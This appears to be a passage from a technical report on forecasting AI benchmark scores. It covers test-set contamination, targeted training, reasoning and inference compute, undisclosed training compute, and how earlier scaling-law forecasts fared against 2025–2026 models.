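After the adjustment, ERNIE-5.5-Flash drops from first to last. The adjusted score counts every leaked question as wrong, so it doesn't estimate what a clean model would have scored. On GSM8K, ERNIE's score falls from 91% to 17%, but only 20% of the questions had not leaked, and it got about 86% of those right. Either the model is good at school mathematics or it had memorised many questions that it didn't recite. The recitation test can't distinguish these possibilities, and a model that recites nothing may still have seen the questions.

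Developers can search their own training data instead. *HRM-Text* (2026) describes a common check, in which developers search the training text for word sequences from the test, then compare scores on questions with much and little overlap. For a 1-billion-parameter model, it reports a significant score difference on DROP, a reading test, when overlap is measured by 13-token matches but not by 20-token matches. Such searches can miss paraphrased questions.

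### Inserting test questions on purpose

Experiments that deliberately add test questions to the training data show how much contamination can raise scores. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. With up to 10 copies, the models scored close to the uncontaminated baseline. At around 100 copies, scores jumped almost to the maximum. When they reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the models they retested scored close to zero again, so those models had memorised solutions without learning the mathematics.

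Loss was far more sensitive than accuracy to leaks. With a single leaked copy, almost all the models reached a lower loss on the test solutions than the curve fitted to clean data reaches at any amount of compute. A forecast that uses answer loss as an intermediate step could therefore go wrong before accuracy shows any sign of a leak.

These doses don't transfer directly to large models. The test set has about 1.4 million tokens, and the largest model trained on about 7 billion. In a 15-trillion-token run, about 2,200 copies of the test set would make up the same share of the data as one copy did in that model's training. However, larger models memorise more easily, which would reduce the number of copies needed for the same effect. In the same experiments, extra training on fresh text diluted the effect.

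Even deliberate contamination doesn't always produce a suspicious score. *Gaperon* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter model whose last 100 billion training tokens included benchmark test sets. The model matched but didn't far exceed the leading models' average, and its accuracy wasn't perfect. A score in line with competitors is therefore weak evidence that a model wasn't trained on test questions.

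Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, used pairs of 8-billion-parameter models that differed only in whether the training data contained test questions. They tried to identify the contaminated MMLU questions from the model's loss. Judged by loss, a question that had appeared once in the training data looked more suspicious than a clean question only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. This rose to 72% for questions that had appeared 16 times and almost 100% for those that had appeared 64 or more times.

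They propose that developers insert a few test questions at known rates to calibrate such a detector, and report that ten can be enough. The corrected score is the average over all questions of

P(contaminated) × P(correct if clean) + (1 − P(contaminated)) × actual result

The actual result on each question is 1 or 0. Suppose 30% of a test's questions leaked, and a model scores 93% on those and 60% on the rest, or about 70% overall. Dropping the leaked questions gives 60%. But if the leaked questions were unusually hard, and the model would have got only 40% of them right without having seen them, the correct figure is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 54%. Estimating that 40% takes much more data than calibrating the detector.

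### How inflated scores distort the forecasting rule

Inflated scores among the models used to fit the curve also cause forecast errors, whose direction depends on which models are affected. The earlier curve with a floor of 25% passes through 30% at 10^22 FLOP and 50% at 10^23, and forecasts 83% at 10^24. If targeted training adds 7 points to the larger model only, the forecast rises to 91%. If it adds 7 points to the smaller model only, the curve becomes flatter and the forecast falls to 68%. If all the fitted models had similar preparation, the curve can still be accurate for a new model prepared the same way.

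A curve fitted to older and newer models together will usually be too steep, because the newer ones often have both more compute and more benchmark-targeted training. A forecaster can add a term for newer models, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did, but must then estimate how much targeted training will increase.

Inflated inputs also distort an observational scaling law's forecasts. In the GSM8K formula of Ruan and colleagues, 7 extra points on MMLU would raise Llama-2 70B's forecast from 60% to 68%. In their AgentBench formula, 30 extra points on HumanEval would raise a forecast from 40% to 59%. A leak like those in MiMo-V2.5 and ERNIE-5.5-Flash could thus make a model look like a much better agent than it is.

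Many questions from the benchmarks commonly used as forecasting inputs appear in web text used for training. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) reports that DCLM-baseline, a large web collection, contains text from 28% of MMLU questions and 33% of ARC Challenge questions. A model trained on this text doesn't necessarily memorise the answers, but the differences between its actual and forecast scores can hint at which scores are inflated. If only the target score is inflated, the model beats its forecast on that target, whereas if the input scores are inflated, it falls short of its forecasts on many clean targets.

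### When targeted training is real skill

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare training on the test task with altitude training, which gave runners an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers didn't ban it, and other athletes took it up. A model that has practised many mathematics problems may likewise be better at mathematics, in which case its higher score is deserved.

Equal tuning can't show whether this is so, because the gap would also close if newer models had learned useful mathematics during pre-training and fine-tuning taught the older ones the same thing. The most informative comparison uses new questions that require the same skill in a different format. The forecaster gives them to the suspected model and to a model with similar compute and no targeted training, then checks whether the original advantage remains.

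| Reason for the advantage | Fresh questions, same format | Fresh questions, different format |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised questions | Disappears | Disappears |
| Selective reporting | Disappears | Disappears |
| Practice with the format | Remains | Disappears |
| Better underlying skill | Remains | Remains |

By this standard, the newer models' advantage on MMLU came mostly from practice with the format, since it vanished when the answer options were no longer listed. The GSM8K advantage is harder to classify because Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did not run a similar format test on GSM8K.

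A forecaster who only wants to predict the published score can include the gain from targeted training if the next model is likely to be trained the same way. Fitting the scaling law to scores on fresh questions in several formats is a safer way to predict how well the model will do on a customer's own problems.

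## Accounting for reasoning training, inference compute and undisclosed training compute

Leaks and targeted training make individual models' scores deviate from the compute trend. From late 2024, a change in training methods affected nearly all leading models at once, and pre-training compute was no longer enough to forecast their scores.

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. A reasoning model writes out long working before it answers. It learns to do this through reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts problems, software checks the answers, and training makes the kinds of attempts that succeed more likely. RL uses training compute that the pre-training figure leaves out. The model's score also depends on how much it is allowed to write during the test.

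DeepSeek's V3 and R1 illustrate the problem because they share the same pre-training. Epoch AI puts V3's total training compute at 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP and R1's at 4.0 × 10^24, about 18% more. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, V3 scores 133.1 and R1 139.7. On a benchmark where scores rise as steeply with ECI as they do on ARC-AGI, that gap would raise a score from 50% to 80%.

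Adding the extra FLOP to the pre-training total still leaves the forecast too low. Llama-2 70B used ten times the compute of Llama-2 7B and scored 15 ECI points higher. At that rate, 18% more compute would add about one point, not 6.6. A fixed correction for reasoning models would soon be out of date, because *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* reports that RL compute grew more than tenfold from o1 to o3.

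### What the faster trend does to an older forecast

Epoch AI fitted one line to the 13 reasoning models that set an ECI record on release and another to 10 record-setting models without reasoning training. The reasoning line rises by 14 points a year and the other by 6.

Suppose a forecaster had extended the slower line. It stood at 135.5 on 27 February 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-4.5, and was rising by 6.4 points a year before rounding. Claude Fable 5 came out 1.28 years later:

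135.5 + 6.4 × 1.28 = 143.7

Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, so the forecast was almost 19 points too low. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 155 and a slope of 0.1, the forecaster would have predicted a score of 24%, while the model's capability implied 68%. About 5 points of the gap already existed in September 2024, when the reasoning line started above the other one. The gap then grew by nearly 8 points a year because the reasoning line was steeper.

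In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI fitted a line with one bend to the scores of all the record-setting models. The best fit put the bend at 8 April 2024, when the rate rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. If this fit is right, a forecast based on earlier data starts out accurate and then falls about 7 points further behind each year.

The estimated bend in April 2024 doesn't rule out reasoning training as the cause, even though it comes five months before the first reasoning model and its 90% interval ends in August 2024. The fit didn't allow for a sudden jump. The two separate lines cross in early February 2024 if extended backwards, so a method that has to join them would put the bend well before September even if nothing changed until then.

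Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight types of trend by fitting each to earlier models' scores and predicting those of later models. Fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best forecasts on three of four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Several other accelerating curves also did well, so the exact growth rate is uncertain.

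The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, and it has little data from before reasoning models. The measures that showed acceleration rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where software can check answers during RL. A forecaster shouldn't assume that the faster rate applies to a benchmark in a field such as legal writing.

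Even the faster line may rise too slowly. Extended to mid-November 2026, it gives a score of 168, with a 90% interval of 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 that month, at the top of the interval, although Epoch AI had by then changed how it fits the index.

### Forecasting a reinforcement learning run

A developer can forecast the gain from RL by fitting a curve to the early part of the run. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* uses

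R = R0 + (A − R0)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate, and R0 is its value before RL. C is the RL compute, measured in GPU-hours (one chip running for an hour). The fraction equals sigmoid(B × ln(C/C_mid)), which is an S-curve in log compute. A is the ceiling, the pass rate the run would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is around that point.

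The researchers fitted the curve to the first part of each run, then kept training to check it. The extended runs followed the forecasts closely. The published values of B and C_mid show how much of the possible gain was left to forecast:

| Run | Fitted up to (GPU-hours) | Extended to (GPU-hours) | Share of gain at end of fit | Share at end of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter model | 8,000 | 16,000 | 90% | 97% |
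| Same model, larger batches | 50,000 | 100,000 | 93% | 98% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 16,000 | 45,000 | 90% | 98% |

The 100,000-hour run is the headline result, but its curve was almost flat by 50,000 hours. The fitted ceiling of 64.5% left room for a rise of at most 3 points over the second half, so a forecast of no change would also have been close. The accuracy of that ceiling is better evidence, because the run levelled off near 65%, whereas a power law fitted to the same first 50,000 hours predicted a ceiling of 100%.

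This ceiling depends on the training recipe. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised it from 52% to 61%. Allowing longer answers raised it further, to 64.5%, but slowed the early gains. At 8,000 GPU-hours, the model with shorter answers had made 90% of its eventual gain, while the one with longer answers had made only 34%. A developer comparing scores at that point could easily pick the recipe with the lower ceiling.

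The forecasts also cover only the pass rate on 1,000 problems held out from the mathematics collection the researchers used for training. AIME 2024 scores rose along with that pass rate, but the researchers didn't test a forecast of them. In runs with small batches, performance on outside benchmarks stalled while the held-out pass rate was still rising.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested forecasts on outside benchmarks. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in two runs, one on mathematics alone and one on mathematics and code, and extended each to nearly twice the compute used in the fit. They compared the S-curve with a straight line in log compute. Both fitted the early data almost perfectly, so those data gave little indication of which would forecast better. At higher compute, the mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line,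 while the mixed run levelled off, following the S-curve.

Forecasts were reliable for mathematics benchmarks and the average score, but much less so for coding and planning. Results outside the training subject also depended on the starting model. The same mathematics training moved Qwen3's and Gemma-3's scores in opposite directions on many other tasks.

### Joining the two kinds of training compute

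A forecast for a finished model needs to cover pre-training and RL together. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) suggests a way to do this for runs that are still well below their ceiling:

score = R_ref + B × log10(C_RL/C_ref)

R_ref is the score at a reference amount of RL compute, C_ref, and B here is the gain from each tenfold increase in that compute. If R_ref is 40% and B is 10 points, a run with ten times as much RL compute as C_ref should score 50%. Pre-training loss strongly predicted R_ref, and B was related to the number of pre-training tokens. A developer could therefore estimate both from small models before starting the large run.

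Pre-training loss predicted scores after a lot of RL better than it predicted scores before any RL. This is encouraging for forecasters because it suggests that pre-training still matters a great deal for the finished model. However, the evidence comes from a single benchmark of medium difficulty, which the researchers chose so that no model would score near the maximum.

### One model, several scores

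Even after training ends, a model's benchmark score depends on how many tokens it can use per problem. A model might solve 50% of the problems with 100,000 tokens each, 62% with 1 million and 73% with 10 million. If a forecaster fits a curve to models tested at the smallest budget and the next model is tested at the largest, its score could be 23 points above the forecast because of the larger budget alone.

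McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured the effect on leading models at the UK AI Security Institute. They compared scores at typical published budgets with scores at much larger ones. The last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases in the budget:

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
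|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Terminal-Bench scores gain nearly as much per tenfold increase in budget as FrontierMath scores do, though the FrontierMath figure is rough because it comes from only 12 problems. Terminal-Bench seems insensitive to the budget only because its typical budget was already close to the larger one.

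These gains are probably larger than an ordinary user would see. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly and counted a problem as solved if any submission was correct. In half the runs, they also told the model whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with that feedback and 8.3 without it.

When a model has several scores, the simplest approach is to use the best one, as Epoch AI does for the ECI. The trend then includes growth in inference compute, and the forecast holds only if that growth continues. Forecasters can also easily mix effort settings by accident. The data behind Epoch AI's earlier estimate pair GPT-5's ECI at high effort with its time horizon at medium effort. A curve fitted to such pairs would underestimate the time horizon at high effort.

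McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at matched inference budgets, but a single low budget can hide progress. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early, while newer ones generally kept gaining as the budget grew. A trend fitted at a small budget would therefore be too flat to forecast what the next model can do with a large one.

The remaining option is to put inference compute into the formula:

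ln(odds) = a + b × log10 C + d × log10 T

T is the number of tokens the model may use per problem. In the invented example above, each tenfold increase in T adds 0.5 to the logit, so d is 0.5. If b is 0.85, using ten times the tokens raises the score as much as multiplying training compute by 10^(0.5/0.85), or about four. d has to be estimated separately for each benchmark, since it would be close to zero on HealthBench. Newer models often gain more from extra tokens, so the formula may need a term that multiplies log C by log T. Estimating that term requires scores for several models at several token budgets, which few benchmarks publish.

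### Compute figures nobody published

All of these formulas need a value for training compute, which is often unavailable for leading models. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audited the public evidence on 62 selected systems up to August 2026. Compute figures were missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including all those released in 2026, but were available for all 35 systems with public weights.

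Even more data is missing when a forecaster needs both compute and a capability measure for the same model. None of the systems with public weights had a METR time horizon, so only seven of the 62 systems had both figures. Costa's sample isn't a complete list of releases, and a different selection would change the exact shares.

Dropping the models without compute figures leaves a biased sample, made up mostly of older models and models with public weights. A curve fitted to that sample describes how those models' developers turn compute into scores, and the developers of the newest closed models may do so quite differently.

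Outsiders therefore estimate the missing values. Epoch AI's notes show several methods:

| Information available | Example | Estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and tokens | Qwen2.5-72B: 6 × 72.7 billion × 18 trillion | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| Chip-hours | gpt-oss-120b: 2.1 million H100-hours, plus 10% for RL | 4.9 × 10^24 |
| Approximate cost | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: a few tens of millions of dollars | 2.7 × 10^25 |
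| Pre-training compute only | Kimi K2 Thinking: 3.0 × 10^24, plus 1% to 100% for later training | 4.2 × 10^24 |

The chip-hours method is fairly robust to different assumptions about chip speed and utilisation. For gpt-oss-120b, Epoch AI assumed a peak speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second and 30% utilisation, which gives 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP before the addition for RL. The European Commission's example values, half that speed and 50% utilisation, give 3.7 × 10^24. The allowance for RL is much closer to a guess, as the range for Kimi K2 Thinking shows. For GPT-5, Epoch AI estimates about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, with a plausible range of 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26.

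### What a threefold error does

The earlier curve with a floor of 25% predicts a score of 50% at 10^23 FLOP and 83% at 10^24. If the compute estimate for a 10^24 FLOP model is three times too high, the prediction rises to 92%, and if it is three times too low, the prediction falls to 69%. A threefold error shifts the prediction by about 16 points in either direction near the curve's midpoint, but barely changes it on a nearly saturated benchmark.

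Errors in the compute of the models used to fit the curve have a different effect. If they are random, they spread the points out sideways and make the fitted curve too flat. Suppose the models' true log10 compute has a standard deviation of 0.5, and a threefold error either way marks the 90% range for each estimate. The error then has a standard deviation of 0.29, and the fitted slope shrinks to about

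0.5²/(0.5² + 0.29²) = 0.75

of its true value. If the flatter curve still passes through 50% at 10^23 FLOP, its forecast for 10^24 drops from 83% to 76%.

Errors in compute estimates don't affect a forecast if they are off by the same factor for every model, including the new one. If outsiders underestimate everyone's compute threefold, the fitted curve shifts along the compute axis and their forecasts stay the same. But a developer that puts its own true compute into that curve would forecast a score of 92% instead of the correct 83%.

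## How observational forecasts fared on later models

In May 2024 Ruan and colleagues published 11 fitted formulas and promised to test them on future models. By 1 September they had collected 20 new base models from eight families, including Llama-3.1, Qwen2, Gemma-2, Yi-1.5, DeepSeek-V2 and Jamba. They kept the coefficients fixed but had to run each new model on the standard benchmarks to get the inputs. The test therefore shows whether the relation between capability and score stayed the same, but not whether anyone could have predicted how capable the new models would be.

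### The preregistered results

Ruan and colleagues present the results as charts and describe them in words:

| Target | Forecasts for the new models |
|---|---|
| Word unscrambling, questions in Persian, 3-digit subtraction, 2-digit multiplication | Accurate, including for Llama-3.1 405B |
| GSM8K with chain of thought, with and without voting | Reasonable, and better than forecasts from compute |
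| GSM8K with plain examples | Somewhat off, but in line with the general trend and better than forecasts from compute |

Because the new models are base models, the test doesn't cover the two agent formulas, which apply to post-trained models.

Some of these targets were much easier to forecast than others. A strong model's score is a weak test of a formula whose curve is already flat at that point. The table uses Qwen1.5-72B, the predecessor of Qwen2-72B, to show where a strong model falls on five of the curves. The last column gives the approximate change in the forecast if the total inside the sigmoid is wrong by 0.5.

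| Target | Forecast for Qwen1.5-72B | Effect of an error of 0.5 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 3-digit subtraction | 100% | Less than 0.1 |
| 2-digit multiplication | 96% | 2 |
| GSM8K, chain of thought and voting | 84% | 7 |
| GSM8K, chain of thought | 80% | 8 |
| GSM8K, plain examples | 23% | 9 |

On both arithmetic tasks, any successor with similar or better benchmark scores would get a forecast near 100%, so accurate forecasts there are weak evidence that the method works for strong models. The GSM8K results are more informative. Forecasts for plain-example prompts were worse than those for chain-of-thought prompts, but the two are about equally sensitive, so sensitivity doesn't explain the gap. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed that newer base models had been trained on more mathematics, but it isn't obvious why that would make forecasts worse for only one way of prompting.

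Llama-3.1 405B, the most ambitious target, used about 450 times as much training compute as the largest model in the usual fit and six times as much as any open model in the original data. In a further check, Ruan and colleagues chose a separate compute cutoff for each of three emergent tasks, the lowest being 8 × 10^21 FLOP, and still got reasonable forecasts. They could see the results when they chose those cutoffs, so this check is weaker than the preregistered one.

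The preregistration has a small flaw because the researchers fixed a minor issue in July 2024, when Qwen2-72B was already public, and the fix slightly changed their results. Llama-3.1 405B came out three weeks after the fix. Such a small correction is unlikely to have decided the outcome.

A more serious limit is how closely the new models resembled the old ones. Of the six families named above, Llama, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek had earlier relatives among the models used in the fit. Jamba is the clearest exception, since it combines the usual transformer design with a different one called Mamba. Forecasts for models from one family also tend to miss in the same direction, so 20 models from eight families provide less evidence than 20 unrelated ones. The collection closed 11 days before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, so the test could not show whether the formulas still work when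 the training method changes.

### New benchmarks, fitted afterwards

The same update to the paper includes forecasts for the second Open LLM Leaderboard's versions of GPQA, MATH and BIG-Bench Hard. Ruan and colleagues fitted new curves for these after the leaderboard's results were available, so the forecasts weren't part of the preregistered test. They compared the forecasts for larger models with the actual scores, and report that the forecasts were reasonable and more accurate than those based on compute.

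The forecasts covered three of the leaderboard's six benchmarks. They excluded IFEval and MUSR because too few existing models did well on them, and MMLU-Pro because it was too easy to predict from MMLU, one of the inputs. Both reasons are sensible, but excluding IFEval and MUSR also removed targets on which the method would probably have struggled.

They also raised the compute cutoff so that the fit would include enough models with useful scores. The paper prints the cutoffs as 16.8, 25.2 and 8.4 × 10^21 FLOP, which would all be lower than the usual 8.4 × 10^22. The exponent is probably a misprint for 10^22, because the first two figures would then match the compute of Qwen1.5-7B and Gemma 7B exactly. If so, the GPQA fit used models with up to twice the usual compute, and the MATH fit used models with up to three times as much. The higher cutoffs make these forecasts easier than the original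 ones, but they still test the fits on larger models.

### Tests on models from 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have published a test of the May 2024 formulas on models from 2025 or 2026. Such a test would be difficult because the formulas require scores on benchmarks such as Winogrande and HellaSwag, which developers have largely stopped reporting. The four emergent tasks also require the probabilities that a model assigns to each answer, which companies with closed models generally don't provide. Most leading developers also no longer release base models.

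A forecaster could try to estimate the missing inputs from newer benchmarks. Costa compared MMLU with MMLU-Pro on six models that had taken both. On the logit scale, each extra unit on MMLU went with 0.976 extra units on MMLU-Pro (95% interval 0.793 to 1.159). If those models averaged 80% on MMLU, a new model one unit above their average on MMLU-Pro should score between 90% and 93% on MMLU. That range changes the GSM8K formula's forecast by at most 4 points, which is tolerable. But Costa calculates that detecting a 10% departure from a slope of 1 would take about 23 models with scores on both tests, and each of the other inputs would need a similar comparison with a newer benchmark.

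The July 2026 leaderboard study by Zhu is the closest substitute for a test on recent models. It applied the same idea, predicting a hidden benchmark from a model's other scores, but didn't use the old formulas. Adding release date and other model details to the three factors didn't improve the predictions further, which suggests that the other scores already contained most of the useful information in those details.

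The test was fairly easy, both because it mixed older and newer models and because, when Zhu hid one work benchmark, the other three were still available as inputs. Hiding all four together would have made it harder. The gain over the plain average was also uncertain for one of the four, τ²-Bench, which tests customer-service agents.

Other studies use scaling laws as a baseline but address different questions. Kearns compared an observational law with a model that allows for measurement error, but tested them on held-out tasks rather than later models, so the result doesn't show whether either method stays accurate as new models are released. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) adds terms for each model family and estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. A family's terms must be estimated from some of its models, so they help little in forecasting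 the first model from a new developer.

The lowest error comes from the easiest of these problems, which is extending the accuracy curve of a model already partway through training. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to do this from the model's earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. The average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped scaling laws. An outsider forecasting a competitor's next release doesn't have this data from earlier in the model's training.

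### The capability index against 2026 models

Forecasts of a capability score are easier to check because Epoch AI keeps scoring new models. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models had risen by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). They projected from this trend that it would reach about 4.4 units by October 2028.

That date is still two years away, but the forecast can be compared with progress so far. The ECI's two anchor models are 20 points apart on the index and 0.84 units apart on Ho and colleagues' scale, so one unit equals about 24 ECI points. Their trend therefore rises about 13 ECI points a year, reaching 161 in early June 2026 and 166 in early November.

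A second forecast can be reconstructed from Epoch AI's September 2026 table. Six reasoning models, from o1-mini to GPT-5, set records between September 2024 and August 2025. A straight line fitted to those six rises by 14.0 points a year. The table below compares both forecasts with the line Epoch AI fitted to all 13 record-setting reasoning models up to June 2026.

| Forecast | Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, 9 November 2026 |
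|---|---|---|
| No change since GPT-5 | 150 | 150 |
| Ho and colleagues, converted to ECI | 161 | 166 |
| Line through six models up to GPT-5 | 162.0 | 167.9 |
| Epoch AI's line through 13 models | Used in the fit | 167.9 |
| Actual score | 162.5 | 174 |

The straight line was accurate up to June 2026. For the seven record-setting models after GPT-5, the line fitted to six models had a root-mean-square error of 1.2 points, compared with 7.9 for assuming no change. This comparison somewhat overstates the line's accuracy as a forecast, because Epoch AI estimated the 2025 scores partly from later results, and because a forecaster would not have known in advance which models would set records.

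The forecasts missed the November result by much more. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) dates the release to 9 November. Bogaart and colleagues report a score of 174, which is 6.1 points above Epoch AI's trend line for that day, or about five months of progress at that trend's pace. The score is about 8 points above the trend of Ho and colleagues, and even the fast end of their interval, roughly 16 points a year, would have given about 170.

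GPT-6 Astra also set a record on the index, according to MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks*. Epoch AI's September table doesn't include the model, but second-hand reports put its score at 169. The line rises from 165.3 on 3 September to 166.1 on 24 September, so for a September release that score would be about 3 or 4 points above the line, well inside the interval.

Two results above the line could mean that progress has sped up again, but part of the gap may come from the index itself. Shifts of one or two points are ordinary. In June, ProPakistani reported scores of 161 for Claude Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro, and by September Epoch AI had raised them to 162.5 and 161.7. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 154.0 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* to 153.1. The switch to the Bayesian method also came after the line was fitted and before Fable 5.2 was scored, so a fair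 comparison would refit the older models with the new method and redraw the line.

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 168 and a slope of 0.1, a forecaster using Epoch AI's line would have predicted a score of 50% for Fable 5.2, while a capability of 174 implies 65%. With ARC-AGI's steeper slope of 0.21, the implied score would be 78%.

### Where the errors grow

An observational forecast first estimates the new model's capability, then converts that estimate into a benchmark score. If the model already exists and has been scored on other benchmarks, the forecaster can measure its capability, and only the conversion is uncertain. In such cases, Ruan and colleagues' forecasts for larger models were off by 2.7 to 13 points, and their formulas remained accurate for the new model families released in summer 2024.

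The first step gets harder as the new model becomes less like the old ones. A single curve shows this. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B and 70B on the same 15 trillion tokens, and Epoch AI's index puts them at 115.4 and 125.5. A straight line through these two points rises by 10.8 points for each tenfold increase in compute. Extending it to other models gives these forecasts:

| Model | What changes | Training compute (FLOP) | Forecast ECI | Actual ECI | Residual |
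|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Size only | 3.8 × 10^25 | 133.9 | 129.0 | −5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Family | 7.8 × 10^24 | 126.5 | 129.1 | +3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Family | 3.4 × 10^24 | 122.6 | 133.1 | +11 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Family and reasoning training | 4.0 × 10^24 | 123.4 | 139.7 | +16 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Family and reasoning training | 4.9 × 10^24 | 124.3 | 140.7 | +16 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Family and reasoning training | 4.2 × 10^24 | 123.6 | 146.1 | +23 |

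A line drawn through only two points is sensitive to error in either one. The 90% interval for Llama 3.1 8B runs from 104 to 121. If its score were 121, the error for the 405B model would disappear, but Kimi K2 Thinking would still be 21 points above its forecast, so the large errors don't depend on this one estimate.

Within a model family, the risk seems to be overestimating how much size improves scores. The Qwen2.5-Coder models show the same pattern as Llama 3.1. A line fitted to the scores of the 1.5B, 3B and 7B versions against the logarithm of size overpredicts the 32B version's score by about 4 points. Such errors are manageable, and a developer can reduce them with more small runs from one recipe, as the hinted forecasts for Delphi did.

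When a model comes from a new family, a compute forecast can be wrong by almost any amount. Qwen2.5-72B scored close to the Llama line, while DeepSeek-V3, released three months later, scored far above it. The main advantage of an observational law is that a handful of benchmark scores from the new family would reveal this difference, which can't be predicted from compute.

Reasoning training adds to the error, as the gap between DeepSeek-V3 and R1 shows. The larger gap for Kimi K2 Thinking also includes ten more months of progress in data and methods. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 and a difficulty equal to Kimi K2 Thinking's forecast capability, the forecast would have been 50%, while the index implied 90%.

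Forecasting from release date instead of compute avoids some of this, but only for the best model at the time. Epoch AI's line stood at about 160 in late April 2026. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 that month, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 149.2 and Mistral Medium 3.5 scored 142.5. A forecast from release date alone would have overestimated the last two by about 11 and 18 points. Pimpale and colleagues' agent forecasts were also limited to leading models, and their largest errors also came after reasoning training spread. Zhang and colleagues' rolling test of the capability boundary doesn't help locate such errors because it left out models beyond the range of compute in the fit.

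A new training method may also make the second step less accurate. If reasoning training helps most with mathematics and programming, a formula fitted to earlier models could overestimate a model's broader ability from a high HumanEval score. Zhu's data include many reasoning models, and the other benchmarks still predicted the hidden benchmark fairly well, but Zhu had refitted the relation on models from the same period. How quickly an old formula goes out of date remains untested.

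The target of a forecast can also change. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Even on a fixed benchmark, scores depend on the set-up. MindStudio reports that GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 ranges from 62.7% with the benchmark's standard interface to 99.9% with different software around the model.
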